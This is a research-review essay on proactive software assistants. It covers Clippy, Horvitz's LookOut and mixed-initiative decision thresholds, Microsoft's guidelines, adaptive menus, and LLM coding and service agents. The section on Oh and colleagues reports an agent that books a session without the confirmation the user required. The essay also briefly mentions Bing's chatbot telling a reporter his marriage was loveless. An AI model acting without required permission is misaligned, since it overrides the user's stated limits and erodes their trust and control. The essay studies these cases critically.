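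Swartz wanted to know whether the Assistant failed because of its execution or its concept, and concluded that both were to blame. The Harvard Crimson's *What Not to Do With a Paper Clip* reports that he considered its offer to help write letters its main fault. Swartz kept his own Assistant turned off, though some of the users he studied found it helpful or entertaining.

### Wrong guesses, bad timing, refusals and the face

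Wrong guesses explain some of the dislike. The Assistant recognised few situations, and Nass complained that it often gave the same useless answer when a user rephrased a question. But Kennedy's experience suggests that it could give good answers, and the offer that people hated most was based on a correct guess about what they were writing.

SIGCIS compares the Office Assistant with the red line that Word draws under words missing from its dictionary. The red line is often wrong, but few people hate it, because they can keep typing and deal with it later. The comparison suggests that interruptions bother people more than errors do, but it doesn't prove this, because the red line also lacks the Assistant's cartoon face.

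The Assistant also repeated its offer to help with a letter however many times the user had rejected it, Nass writes in *How I Made Clippy Lovable*, an excerpt from his 2010 book. He thought that fixing such behavior would have required advanced artificial intelligence. That seems wrong in this case, since Word could have counted the refusals and stopped offering after the second one.

Gustafsson (2004), in *Making Agents Less Annoying*, tested an agent that suggested moves in the board game Othello and made fewer suggestions when the player ignored them. The agent's size and position on the screen showed how much advice to expect. Players found it less distracting than an agent that gave advice on every turn. Othello is very different from office work, but the result supports the idea that refusals are useful information even when a program cannot tell why the user refused.

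The character is the hardest of the four explanations to assess, because Nass and Reeves's research can support either side. Microsoft concluded from it that a friendly character would make software easier to use. The programmer Alan Cooper, quoted by the software company Command AI, drew the opposite conclusion, arguing that designers do not need to add a face if people already respond to computers as though they were people. The same research implies that people will resent a character that interrupts them, much as they would resent a colleague who did.

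In 1998 Microsoft asked Nass for evidence that Clippy could be improved. He changed how the character responded to failure but not how it guessed what users wanted. After each answer, Clippy asked whether it had been helpful. If the user clicked "no", it said it was angry and opened an email complaining to Microsoft about the help system. Nass showed this version to 25 people and reports that all of them loved it.

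People warmed to the character even though its help was no better, so its manners mattered. However, Nass describes no comparison group, and the joke was new to everyone who saw it. The demonstration has the same weakness as Microsoft's own tests, because it cannot show whether people would still laugh after a month.

The evidence suggests that people disliked the Assistant mainly for its bad timing and its failure to learn from refusals. The character probably made both problems worse by giving people someone to be angry with. But the character can't fully explain the dislike, because many users liked the characters, and Sinofsky's team was still receiving affectionate letters about "the little guy" years later.

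### Was good inference stripped out?

Horvitz told *The Economist* a few years after the release that the Assistant had failed because Office did not use enough of his group's technology. Sinofsky recalls in his memoir that the interview hurt him and that he felt the researchers shared responsibility for the failure. According to Pratley, many people in the Office group thought the idea would not have worked acceptably even with an ideal implementation. Others believed that a little more work would have made it useful to those who wanted it without annoying everyone else.

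Horvitz has a strong case on the interruptions. The letter offer did not come from his model, and the prototype had remedies for the main complaints, including the slider, the window that users did not have to dismiss, and the rule against repeating ignored offers.

The Lumière group's own studies are the best evidence that the full system might not have worked well. Human experts who could see the whole screen were often unsure what users wanted, and their mistakes misled people. A program working from a partial record of clicks would probably have done worse. The 1998 paper gives no figures for how often people welcomed Lumière's offers of help, so nobody can say how well the full system would have worked in daily use. Expanding it from 40 problems to thousands would also have been difficult, because experts had estimated many of the prototype's probabilities by hand.

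Office 97 most needed Lumière's restraint, which does not depend on accurate inference. A slider and a record of refusals would have reduced unwanted action even if the guesses had been no better. The Assistant would also have missed more chances to help, but users could still have clicked it and asked.

Sinofsky came to doubt that complexity was what held people back. In his memoir he argues that they were afraid a wrong command would ruin hours of work, and that children who grew up with computers did not have this fear. If he is right, a reliable way to undo mistakes would have helped beginners more than a guru would have. Teitelman had relied on the same safeguard when he paired DWIM with UNDO.

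### Withdrawal and return

Microsoft withdrew the Assistant in stages. On 11 April 2001 it announced that Office XP, due on 31 May, would come with the Assistant turned off, though users could turn it back on. In the announcement, product manager Lisa Gurry said that the new version was so easy to use that Clippy was no longer "necessary, or useful". The company joked about the demotion by pretending that Clippy was campaigning to get its job back. It removed the Assistant from Office in 2007.

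By then some people had grown fond of Clippy. Sinofsky noticed the change on recruiting trips in about 2002 or 2003, when students stopped mocking it and began saying they missed it. Some of this affection came from people who remembered it on a parent's computer and had never had to work with it. Others used Clippy to make fun of newer software, and *Intelligent Failures* (Baym, Shifman et al., 2019) studies the resulting memes as commentary on digital assistants.

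Microsoft's later assistants drew comparisons with Clippy. When Microsoft presented a range of conversational bots in 2016, Fortune (2016) wrote that people of a certain age could think only of a souped-up Clippy. Coppock, in *Julie Larson-Green explains why Clippy was ahead of its time*, reports that Larson-Green, a Microsoft executive, described Clippy as ahead of its time and the voice assistant Cortana as the future. Sinofsky does not accept that Clippy was ahead of its time. He considers the idea reasonable and its execution not especially bad, but "decidedly 1997".

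Clippy appeared briefly at the 2023 launch of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which was built on a language model. Soon afterwards, the chatbot told a *New York Times* reporter that it loved him and that his marriage was loveless. Fast Company's *Why the ghost of Clippy haunts today’s AI chatbots* argues that such episodes make Nass and Reeves's findings more relevant than in the 1990s. It is harder to stay detached from software that holds a conversation than from a laughable paperclip with a few stock phrases.

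In October 2025 Microsoft gave its Copilot assistant an optional animated character called Mico, which changes colour and expression during spoken conversations. Unlike the paperclip in Word, Mico appears after the user has chosen to start talking, so it does not interrupt. This design does not resolve complaints about unrequested help in the company's other products. On the 25th anniversary of the 2001 announcement, Tom's Hardware's *Clippy, Microsoft’s hapless Office assistant, was retired 25 years ago today* (2026) compared the old Assistant to the more than 100 Copilots that Microsoft now offers.

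## LookOut and the principles of mixed-initiative interfaces

While Office users were dismissing the paperclip, Eric Horvitz was working on LookOut, a program with a much narrower job. It ran alongside Outlook, Microsoft's email and calendar program, and tried to infer whether someone reading a message wanted to schedule a meeting. In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, Horvitz (1999) used LookOut to argue that the debate between Maes and Shneiderman offered a false choice. He thought designers should neither build clever software to patch a bad interface nor give up automation that would save people real work.

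His alternative was mixed initiative, a design in which user and system can each start an action, ask a question or take over.

### What LookOut did with an email

When a user opened a message, LookOut used its header, subject and body to estimate p, the probability that the user would want to see the calendar or make an appointment. The estimate came from a text classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples which words distinguish one kind of text from another. Horvitz first trained it on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to scheduling.

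If the estimated probability that the user wanted help was low, LookOut did nothing, and if it was in the middle range, LookOut asked. If the probability was high, LookOut searched the text for a date and time, opened the calendar and filled in a draft appointment, which the user could edit before saving. It could work out that "tomorrow" in a message written yesterday meant today, and it assigned typical times to phrases such as "grab lunch". Even a wrong guess usually left the user near the right part of the calendar.

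Users chose how much initiative LookOut took. In manual mode it acted only when they clicked its icon, but the icon could show a red tick whenever LookOut would have acted on its own, and hovering over it displayed the planned action. This let people check the program's guesses before letting it act on them. In the most sociable mode, an animated character asked its question aloud and listened for answers such as "sure" or "go away". If nobody answered, it made an apologetic gesture and disappeared.

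DWIM, by contrast, treated silence as consent to a spelling correction. LookOut's rule is better for an offer of help, because the user has not asked for anything and may be too busy to reply.

### The purposes of the twelve principles

Several principles concern whether the program should help at all. Automation should do something that is harder to do by hand, and the program should allow for its uncertainty about what the user wants. It should weigh the likely benefits and drawbacks of acting, and ask a question when the answer would settle an important doubt. Word's offer to help with a letter did not meet the first of these principles, since it led to a long series of forms that few people needed.

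The next principles are that a program should time its actions according to where the user's attention is, and should behave as people expect a considerate assistant to. Horvitz compared LookOut to a courteous butler who notices when someone is too busy even to respond.

Another group of principles limits the harm of bad guesses. The program should attempt less when it is unsure, and users should be able to start or stop the service easily, reject an offer with little effort, and finish or correct what the program has begun. If LookOut failed to offer help, the user could usually get it with one click on the icon.

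The remaining principles are that the program should remember recent exchanges, so that the user can refer back to them, and should improve by observing the user. LookOut saved a message as relevant to scheduling if the user opened the calendar soon after reading it. It could therefore learn from occasions when it had wrongly failed to offer help, which a program that records only the responses to its own offers cannot do.

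In *AI as Design Material*, a 2026 university lecture, Mutlu sorts the principles under four questions for designers: whether acting is worthwhile, whether the system knows enough, whether the timing is right, and whether the user can stay in control. Mutlu advises that the system act only if every answer is yes. This rule is easy to apply but stricter than Horvitz's own method, under which a system may still act on an uncertain guess if the help is valuable and a mistake would do little harm.

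### Deriving the thresholds

Horvitz's method assigns each possible outcome a utility, a number that measures how good the outcome is for the user. The table uses invented numbers. G means that the user has the goal of scheduling, and ¬G means that the user does not. A means that the system acts, ¬A means that it waits, and D (for dialogue) means that it asks.

| | User wants to schedule (G) | User does not (¬G) |
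|---|---|---|
| LookOut acts (A) | 1 | 0.2 |
| LookOut waits (¬A) | 0.4 | 1 |
| LookOut asks (D) | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The program does not know which column applies, so it weights the two by their probabilities:

value of acting = p·u(A,G) + (1 − p)·u(A,¬G)

value of waiting = p·u(¬A,G) + (1 − p)·u(¬A,¬G)

With these utilities, acting is worth 0.2 + 0.8p and waiting is worth 1 − 0.6p. On a graph, the line for acting rises with p and the line for waiting falls. They cross at p*, the action threshold. Setting the two values equal and solving for p gives:

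p* = harm of unwanted action ÷ (harm of unwanted action + harm of missed help)

The harm of an unwanted action is u(¬A,¬G) − u(A,¬G), or 0.8 here. The harm of missed help is u(A,G) − u(¬A,G), or 0.6. The threshold is the first harm divided by the sum of the two, 0.8 ÷ 1.4, or 0.57. It depends only on the ratio of the two harms. If they are equal, the program should act whenever the user is more likely than not to want help. If an unwanted action is nine times as bad as missed help, the program should act only when the probability that the user wants help is above 90 per cent.

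Horvitz's formula can be used to correct intuitions about when a system should act. One of Mutlu's examples is a watch that detects a fall, asks whether the wearer is all right and calls the emergency services after 60 seconds. By the formula, the threshold for calling should be low, because a false call is embarrassing and a missed one may be fatal. Mutlu instead describes the threshold as high but justified by the stakes. Asking first makes a low threshold acceptable because the wearer can stop a false call, but the watch has to treat silence as consent to call, since an unconscious person cannot answer.

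Asking the user adds another line to the graph, with expected utility p·u(D,G) + (1 − p)·u(D,¬G). In this example, a question is a small delay for a user who wants to schedule and a small nuisance for one who doesn't. Its utility is 0.8 in both cases, so the line is flat.

| p | Value of waiting | Value of asking | Value of acting | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.36 | Wait |
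| 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.60 | Ask |
| 0.9 | 0.46 | 0.80 | 0.92 | Act |

The program should now wait until p reaches 0.33, where 1 − 0.6p falls to 0.8, and act once p passes 0.75, where 0.2 + 0.8p rises above 0.8. Between these two thresholds it should ask. If it could not ask, it would act at p = 0.6, even though it would be wrong four times in ten.

A question is worth asking only if it disrupts the user little. At p = 0.57, acting and waiting are each worth about 0.66, and at any other probability one of them is worth more than that. If a question is worth less than 0.66, perhaps because it covers the message the user is reading, the program should not ask it at any value of p.

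Now suppose the action is irreversible and has a utility of −3 when unwanted. (Horvitz used a scale from zero to one, but shifting or stretching the scale does not move the thresholds.) Acting is then worth 4p − 3, which beats asking only when p is above 0.95. The lower threshold stays at 0.33, so the program should ask over a much wider range of probabilities. The command interpreter in the Jargon File story about `delete` made no allowance for irreversible actions.

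The thresholds also depend on the user's situation. Horvitz noted that an unwanted action does more harm when someone is concentrating on another task, which raises p*. A large screen lowers it, because an unneeded window is less likely to cover the user's work. Missed help may matter more to people in a hurry, which would lower p*, but they may also mind interruptions more, so the net effect is hard to predict without asking them.

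### When to offer, and how much

An offer of help can be right but badly timed, for example if it comes before the user has read the message. Horvitz added code to LookOut that measured how long people looked at a message before they called up LookOut's scheduling service themselves. In data from several users, this delay roughly followed an S-shaped curve as messages got longer, rising slowly, then steeply, and then levelling off. It may level off because people skim long messages or find the details of a meeting before they reach the end.

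His published sample comes from one user and covers delays of up to about ten seconds and messages of up to about 2,500 bytes, or some 400 words. LookOut used a timing model based on these studies by default, but users could instead set a fixed delay or have it learn from their own reading habits. The studies recorded when people sought help, which may be slightly later than when they would have welcomed an offer.

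LookOut could also adjust how much it did. When it detected that a message was about a meeting but couldn't determine which day the sender meant, it opened the calendar at the relevant week and let the user choose the day. Horvitz's principle was that an uncertain program should do less but do it correctly.

The same arithmetic shows when this is sensible. Suppose that a draft appointment on the right day is worth 1, one on the wrong day is worth 0.1, and a view of the whole week is worth 0.7 whichever day is right. LookOut should fill in a day only if that day has at least a two-thirds chance of being right. The week view also makes it clear that the user still has to choose a day, an advantage these numbers don't include. A filled-in appointment looks finished, so a hurried user might save it without checking, much as hurried writers accepted "Cupertino".

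### Weak points in the calculation

LookOut came with default utilities, and users could change them or set the two thresholds directly, as users of Maes's agents did. Choosing a threshold is easier than putting a value on an interruption, but it implies the same judgement. If the system cannot ask first, a user who sets the threshold for acting at 90 per cent has in effect decided, perhaps without realising it, that one unwanted action is as bad as nine missed chances to help.

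Stating all the values would take a lot of work. Horvitz, Kadie and colleagues describe a later system in *Models of Attention in Computing and Communication* that put a dollar value on each incoming message and subtracted the cost of disturbing the user. It distinguished about 15 states of attention, such as concentrated solo work, and the cost of each kind of alert could differ in each state. Just four kinds of alert would mean 60 costs. The system offered defaults that users could adjust with sliders, but people often leave defaults alone, so the designers probably chose the values for most users.

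The thresholds also depend on an accurate p. Horvitz trained the classifier on equal numbers of relevant and irrelevant messages, but most people's mail contains far fewer messages about meetings. Suppose that one message in ten calls for scheduling. If a classifier that assumes an even split gives a probability of 80 per cent, the evidence in the message favours scheduling by four to one. Combined with the true starting odds of one to nine, that gives odds of four to nine, or about 31 per cent. In the worked example, the program would open the calendar when it should have done nothing. Continued training on the user's own mail could reduce the error, but Horvitz gives no figures for how well LookOut's probabilities matched what people wanted.

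Language models can have the same problem. *Last Step Matters* (2026) reports that halfway through long tasks, an agent's average stated confidence was 77 per cent, while its success rate was 31 per cent. These figures concern success at the task, not understanding of the user, but a rule that trusted such confidence estimates would still act far too often.

A harder problem arises when the user has a goal that the program doesn't model. LookOut estimated only whether the user wanted the calendar. A message cancelling Thursday's meeting mentions a meeting and a day, and its reader may well want to open the calendar, so a high p could be accurate. But the reader wants to delete an appointment, and LookOut's service was to create one. Adjusting the threshold would not fix this, because the calculation did not include cancelling as an option. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) makes a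 related point, that mixed-initiative systems decide about one candidate service within a bounded interaction. LookOut's safeguard was that the user saw the draft before saving it.

The 1999 paper offers little evidence from users of how much these problems mattered. Apart from the timing data, it reports no measurements of people using LookOut, such as how many offers were unwanted or whether people scheduled meetings faster than with Outlook alone. The principles therefore rest mainly on argument and on experience with the prototype. According to Mutlu, LookOut never became a product, although Horvitz's web page for the paper records that it appeared briefly in a Microsoft television commercial in January 1999.

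### Microsoft's eighteen guidelines

Twenty years later, Horvitz and twelve colleagues collected 168 recommendations from research papers, articles and industry, and reduced them to 18 rules in *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction* (Amershi, Weld et al., 2019). Eight of the rules correspond to principles from the LookOut paper, including timing services to suit the user's current task, making unwanted help easy to dismiss, and limiting what the system does when it is uncertain. An autocomplete feature follows the last of these rules when it offers three or four words without inserting one.

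The new list leaves out the principle behind the thresholds, that a program should weigh costs, benefits and uncertainties when deciding what to do. Amershi and colleagues excluded it because they wanted rules that a designer could check by looking at an interface, and this weighing happens in the underlying model. The choice is reasonable for a checklist, but a product could follow the rules on dismissal and correction and still offer help far too often.

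The researchers tested the rules with 49 people who worked in or studied interface design. Each looked for examples in one of 20 popular products, such as a voice assistant or a music recommender. After removing duplicates and misunderstandings, the researchers had 313 cases in which a product followed a rule and 277 in which it broke one. One of the rules that products broke most often was to explain why the system did what it did. One participant found it hard to judge whether a product held back when uncertain, because nothing on the screen showed when it was uncertain.

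This study shows that designers could understand the guidelines and apply them to many products, but not that products that follow them serve people better. Microsoft has since built tools around the guidelines. A Microsoft Research webinar page, *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction*, lists design patterns and a "playbook" that generates test scenarios from likely failures.

### The same calculation with language models

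*Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (Shaikh, Sapkota et al., 2025), which Horvitz co-authored, describes Gumbo, an assistant that uses a language model for the whole calculation. Gumbo takes screenshots as a person works and turns them into statements about that person, each with a confidence score. It might conclude that someone is probably going to a wedding in Chicago and owns no formal clothes. The model then drafts a suggestion to look for suit hire and estimates the probability that the user would find it useful, how much it would help if so, and how bad an unwanted or a missed suggestion would be. Gumbo shows the suggestion if the expected value of interrupting is higher than that of not interrupting.

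This spares users from stating their utilities, but it replaces their judgement with more guesses. Too many suggestions still passed the test. Shaikh and colleagues attributed this to Horvitz's framework, which assesses each action separately, even though a tenth suggestion in one minute is more annoying than the first. They added a limit of one suggestion a minute. Gumbo also starts on the work when it can do so without irreversible effects, so it might search for suit hire shops but would not order a suit.

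Five acquaintances of the researchers, or friends of acquaintances, used Gumbo for four days after a day in which it only observed them. They rated a quarter of its suggestions 6 or 7 out of 7 and judged about 79 per cent of a sample of its statements about them to be correct. The trial provides only weak evidence for the paper's description of the confidence scores as calibrated. The average squared gap between stated probability and outcome was 0.28, where zero is perfect, and a program that always gave a probability of 50 per cent would have scored 0.25. The errors came from too little confidence, which would tend to make Gumbo miss chances to help more often than take unwanted action.

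Language models can also help when the user's goal is missing from the program's list. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) have a model propose several things the user might mean and revise the list as the conversation goes on. Their program asks a question only if the answer should improve its next action enough to justify asking. When users could easily correct a wrong answer, asking first often had no advantage. The model could list cancelling a meeting even if no programmer had foreseen that goal, though it might still miss it.

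Under Horvitz's rule, a sufficiently high p can justify almost any action. Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Service Agents*, argue that no expected benefit should outweigh a lack of authorisation. An agent without permission to book a flight may ask for it, but may not infer it from similar bookings the user has accepted. They also show that a fixed threshold on p is not always the best rule, because two suggestions may be equally likely to meet a need, yet one may be badly made or risky to carry out.

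A study with 30 participants supports separating permission from usefulness. In one scenario from Oh, Do and colleagues (2026), in *Foundations of Proactive Agents*, someone taking a language class tells an agent to always ask for confirmation before booking a review session. The agent asks on the second day, but on the fourth it books a session without asking, in a free slot and with the right details. By Horvitz's table this is a success, because the system acted and the user had the goal.

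Participants who read such logs disagreed. On a five-point scale, their trust fell by an average of 1.86 points when an agent that had respected the user's wishes stopped doing so, and rose by only 1.27 when an agent made the opposite change. In a sequence where the agent behaved well, overstepped once and then behaved well again, trust started at 4.43 and ended at 3.43, although people rated the last action as appropriate. They were judging written scenarios, so the size of the effect may differ for people who use an agent over time. But the result suggests that one unapproved action also makes the user less willing to accept later help, a loss that a calculation for a single moment leaves out.

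Oh and colleagues also found strong support for Horvitz's concern with timing. Participants accepted correct but unrequested help in 27 per cent of cases when it competed with what they were doing. They accepted help in 98 per cent of cases when the agent worked overnight, even though the result needed correcting in the morning.

The researchers then tested nine language models with simulated users who differed in whether they wanted an agent to prepare material, suggest a change or carry it out on each task. The best model, Claude Opus 5, matched the user's preference 52 per cent of the time, and the others ranged from 39 to 51 per cent. Larger models in the same family did better. Giving GPT-5.6 Sol more time to reason improved the quality of its work, but its match with users' preferences levelled off.

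## Experiments on adaptive menus and proactive assistants

Shneiderman ended the 1997 debates by asking for experiments on how real users performed with agents, and Horvitz's LookOut paper reported few such measurements. Menus were a convenient place to start because a guess about which command someone will choose next is either right or wrong, and researchers can time its effects to a fraction of a second.

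### Office 2000's short menus

Microsoft released adaptive menus to the public in Office 2000, before the main experiments on them. Each menu first opened in a short form that showed only some of its commands. To see the rest, users waited a few seconds or clicked an arrow at the bottom. A command they chose from the full menu appeared in the short one next time, then dropped out if they stopped using it. Users could turn the feature off or reset its record of their habits, but could not view or edit that record.

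Very early versions of Word and Excel also had short menus, according to Microsoft's *New Rectangles to the Rescue?*, but users switched to the full menus themselves with a command. By the late 1990s the trade press was calling Office "bloated", and Microsoft meant the self-adjusting menus to make it look simpler.

Jensen Harris, who worked on the redesign that followed, explains in Microsoft's *Combating the Perception of Bloat (Why the UI, Part 3)* why adaptive menus failed. People used such a wide range of commands that no initial short menu suited everyone. Customers also expected commands to stay in their familiar order, so when the menu expanded, the hidden commands had to appear among the visible ones. Anyone who hadn't found a command in the short menu had to start again from the top. Worse, a command could be in the short menu one day and missing two days later.

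Harris writes that most customers, especially companies, turned the feature off. Microsoft's *The End of Personalized Menus* (January 2006) announced that full menus would be the default in the next version of Office. One reader replied that the vast majority of users did not know they could turn the short menus off. Both claims may be true if "customers" means the departments that set up computers for whole companies, but neither Harris nor the reader gave figures. Harris was also promoting a replacement, and so had a reason to dwell on the old menus' faults.

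Another reader described a problem for support staff. They would tell a caller to choose the seventh item in a menu, and the caller would see only six.

### Menus that users arrange and menus that arrange themselves

In *A Comparison of Static, Adaptive, and Adaptable Menus*, Findlater and McGrenere (2004) tested three kinds of menu with 27 students. They took a record of one administrative assistant's work in Word and disguised the commands so that the students' experience of Word wouldn't affect the results. New in the File menu, for example, became Paris in a menu of cities. Every student made the same 200 selections twice with each kind of menu, and the fastest third earned an extra $10.

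Each menu had a separate section at the top for four commands. In the fixed menu, these were the four the student would need most often. The self-arranging menu started with the same four, but the program changed them as the student worked so that the section held two frequently used commands and two recently used ones. In the user-arranged menu, the section started empty, and students could fill it during a break between the two passes.

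| Menu | First pass | Second pass | Students who liked it best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 327 seconds | 307 seconds | 4 |
| Self-arranging | 354 seconds | 332 seconds | 8 |
| User-arranged | 411 seconds | 319 seconds | 15 |

On the second pass, the fixed menu was faster than the self-arranging one by about an eighth of a second per selection. The user-arranged menu was also faster than the self-arranging one, except among students who tried the user-arranged menu first. Four of the five students who failed to arrange their menus properly were in that group, perhaps because they had not yet used a menu with the right commands at the top. The 22 students who arranged their menus properly were as fast with them as with the fixed menu.

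The fixed menu sets an unusually high standard because the researchers, unlike most designers, knew in advance which commands each student would have to select. A more realistic comparison is with the user-arranged menu on the first pass, when its top section was empty and it worked like an ordinary Word menu. The self-arranging menu was 57 seconds faster than that. The program's guesses may therefore have been better than no arrangement, although the researchers did not test this difference and the program had started with the best four commands in place.

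Arranging the menus by hand took 142 seconds on average. Students who arranged them properly saved about 26 seconds per 200 selections compared with the self-arranging menu, and the administrative assistant took roughly four weeks to make that many selections. At this rate, it would take about five months to save as much time as the arranging took. Many people would reasonably not bother, but the students clearly liked having control. Fifteen of them called the self-arranging menu the most frustrating, and only one said this of the user-arranged menu.

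In an earlier field study, McGrenere and colleagues compared a version of Word that people arranged themselves with Office 2000's menus. About two-thirds of the participants preferred the version they had arranged. But Gajos, Czerwinski and colleagues point out in *Exploring the Design Space for Adaptive Graphical User Interfaces* (2006) that this version also showed far fewer commands, so people may have liked its simplicity as much as the control it gave them.

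### Copying a command or moving it

Gajos and colleagues built three versions of Word that each presented the commands a user was likely to need in a different way. The first copied likely commands to an extra toolbar and left the originals in place. The second moved likely commands from pop-up menus to the main toolbar, which pushed other buttons aside. The third highlighted likely commands in magenta. In theory, the second version should have saved the most clicks, because it moved only commands that were hard to reach.

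Twenty-six experienced computer users completed flowcharts, marked up quotations and edited posters with each version and with an unchanging one. They rated the copying version, but not the moving version, significantly higher than the unchanging one. Several people found it disorienting when buttons vanished from the pop-up menus in the moving version. The tasks involved too much thinking for differences in speed to show, so the team ran a second experiment in which eight researchers only clicked the buttons they were shown.

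In that experiment, the copying version was significantly faster than the unchanging one, while the moving version's speed advantage over the unchanging one narrowly missed significance. The copying and moving versions did not differ significantly in speed, so the case for copying rests more on what people liked than on speed. Both were faster when the program predicted the next command correctly 70 per cent of the time than when it did so 30 per cent of the time.

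Older experiments suggest that moving items does the most harm when people have learned where to find them. In *Dynamic versus static menus* (1989), Mitchell and Shneiderman gave 63 people menus that kept the most frequently chosen items at the top. According to Gajos and colleagues' review, people performed worse with these menus and strongly preferred fixed ones. But a telephone directory that Greenberg and Witten tested in 1985 worked well while constantly restructuring itself. It had more than a thousand entries, too many for anyone to have memorised their positions.

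How often a menu changes may also matter. In 1994 Sears and Shneiderman had good results with menus that rearranged themselves once per session, whereas Findlater and McGrenere's menus could change after every selection.

### Accuracy against predictability

A program can follow a simple rule that users understand, or a more complex one that is right more often but harder to predict. For *Predictability and Accuracy in Adaptive User Interfaces* (2008), Gajos, Everitt and colleagues had 23 volunteers find a series of buttons in Word. An extra toolbar held copies of eight buttons, and it included the one they needed either 50 or 70 per cent of the time.

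The predictable toolbar showed the eight most recently used commands, a rule that most participants worked out. The unpredictable toolbar's commands changed at random, in a sequence the researchers had chosen so that the toolbar contained the needed command just as often.

| | Unpredictable, 50% | Predictable, 50% | Unpredictable, 70% | Predictable, 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time for the task | 196 s | 199 s | 176 s | 177 s |
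| Frustration (1–7) | 4.23 | 3.50 | 2.55 | 2.73 |
| Feeling of control (1–7) | 3.19 | 4.41 | 4.27 | 5.05 |
| Knew when the toolbar would help (1–7) | 1.95 | 3.24 | 2.64 | 4.24 |

Greater accuracy cut the time by about a tenth, while predictability made no significant difference. Participants found the unpredictable toolbar with 70 per cent accuracy more useful and less frustrating than the predictable one with 50 per cent, although the researchers had expected predictability to matter more for satisfaction. People felt more in control when either accuracy or predictability improved, but only predictability significantly improved their sense of when the toolbar would help.

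A calculation with invented numbers shows why accuracy affects speed. Suppose a glance at the toolbar takes half a second and finding the right button there saves 1.2 seconds. Someone who always looks gains 0.34 seconds per command at 70 per cent accuracy (0.7 × 1.2 − 0.5) and 0.1 seconds at 50 per cent, but loses 0.14 seconds at 30 per cent. Predictability can also help by letting people skip glances that would be wasted. Eye-tracking provided weak evidence of this in a small sample of 16 participants, who looked at the toolbar in vain 34 per cent of the time when it was predictable and 41 per cent when it was not.

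The experiment compared only two levels of accuracy, so it cannot show how much accuracy would offset a given loss of predictability. It also left every original button in place, so a wrong prediction wasted only a glance instead of hiding a command, as wrong predictions did in Office 2000's menus.

### False alarms and misses in an inbox

A program like LookOut has to decide whether to offer help at all, whereas an extra toolbar always shows something. Offering help more readily means missing fewer chances to help but taking more unwanted actions. Kocielnik, Amershi and Bennett (2019) tested this tradeoff in *Will You Accept an Imperfect AI?* with a mock-up of Outlook that highlighted meeting requests in emails. Clicking a highlight opened a shortcut for adding the meeting to the calendar, with the date and time already worked out.

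The researchers recruited 400 people online and analysed the results of the 325 who passed an attention check. Each person dealt with 20 messages, and the assistant classified ten of them correctly. One version made eight false alarms and two misses, and the other made two false alarms and eight misses.

People rated the version with more false alarms about 13 percentage points more accurate and accepted it more readily, by 5.65 to 5.12 on a seven-point scale. The researchers, like many designers, had expected people to prefer the version with fewer false alarms. Their explanation is that a wrong highlight is easy to ignore, while a miss means reading the message carefully and entering the meeting by hand. If ignoring a wrong highlight takes two seconds and recovering from a miss takes 18, Horvitz's formula gives an action threshold of only 10 per cent.

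The design weakens the comparison somewhat. The reported counts imply that people with the miss-prone version had 13 real meeting requests in their inbox and the others had seven, so the first group had more work to do however the assistant performed. The scale for rating accuracy also ran from "never correctly detects meetings" to "always". Someone who took this literally would rate the share of real requests the assistant found, which was higher for the false-alarm-prone version (71 per cent) than for the miss-prone one (38 per cent).

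Before starting, some participants saw a gauge stating that the assistant was 50 per cent accurate, examples of how it classified sentences, or a slider for choosing between more and fewer detections. They spent an average of about 15 seconds on this material. Among people with the miss-prone version, acceptance averaged 5.23 for those who saw one of the three and 4.56 for those who saw none. The material had no significant effect on acceptance of the false-alarm-prone version, perhaps because that version already roughly met people's expectations.

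The slider had the clearest effect, although only 18 people saw it alone with the miss-prone version of the assistant. The researchers had already assigned each person a version, so moving the slider apparently did not change which errors the assistant made. If so, the slider made people more tolerant by offering them control, even though it gave them none.

### Programming assistants that offer help unasked

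Language models can offer much more specific help than a highlighted sentence can, but the user has to spend more time judging it. In *Need Help?*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) added a chat assistant to a web-based code editor. When the programmer paused, the assistant made suggestions such as bug fixes and new tests, normally at least 20 seconds after the last one. It offered debugging help as soon as a program failed. Each suggestion appeared as a one-line summary that the programmer could open or ignore.

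Sixty-five students each spent 20 minutes with one of three versions of this assistant and 20 minutes with an ordinary one that only answered questions. They completed 12 to 18 per cent more tasks when the assistant offered help unasked. One version waited only five seconds between suggestions and showed five at a time instead of three. It still made students more productive, but the share who preferred it to the ordinary assistant was half as large as for the other two versions. This version also lacked some guiding instructions, so the frequency of suggestions may not be the only cause.

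The ordinary assistant had no access to the students' code, so students had to copy or describe it. Some of the gain may therefore have come from the proactive assistant's access to the code rather than from its unprompted messages.

Pu, Lazaro and colleagues (2025), in *Assistance or Disruption?*, found no such gain in speed. Eighteen programmers each built three small Python projects. One version of the assistant responded only to requests and comments in the code. The second also sent messages and edited code without being asked. The third added a visible cursor and grouped its messages by their place in the code. Projects took just under 17 minutes on average, and times did not differ significantly between versions.

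People spent less time interpreting each response from the two versions that took the initiative, about 19 seconds compared with 34.5 for the version that waited, but they felt more disrupted. On a seven-point scale, disruption averaged 1.56 with the version that waited, 4.61 with the second version and 3.78 with the third. The difference between the last two was not statistically significant, so the experiment provides only weak evidence that a visible cursor reduces disruption.

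Of 398 unrequested interventions, people used 53 per cent, ignored or failed to notice 35 per cent, and found 12 per cent disruptive. They often welcomed help just after running a program, but were less receptive when they had only stopped typing, because they were often thinking hard and wanted to try the problem themselves first. Lumière had treated a pause as a sign that someone might need help, and Chen and colleagues used pauses as a cue for suggestions.

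Some of Pu's participants worried that they no longer understood their own code. One said that "the more proactivity there was, the less ownership I felt". Half of the group came to rely on the assistant to write the code and became observers or reviewers. The researchers did not test what people understood, so the shorter interpretation times could reflect clearer help or less careful reading.

*Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI* (Kuo, Sergeyuk and colleagues, 2026) reports a field study at the software company JetBrains that followed 15 developers through five days of professional work on their own projects. The assistant offered help 229 times, after a vague request, a rejected edit or a commit (the recording of a finished piece of work in the project's history). Developers engaged with 52 per cent of the offers after a commit but dismissed 62 per cent of those after a rejected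 edit.

This supports Horvitz's advice about timing, but the researchers did not assign the moments at random, and the kind of help also differed. After a commit, the assistant offered to review the work. After the developer rejected an edit, it offered more help with that edit. Developers took 45 seconds to interpret well-timed offers and 101 seconds to interpret answers they had asked for, but they may have asked about harder problems.

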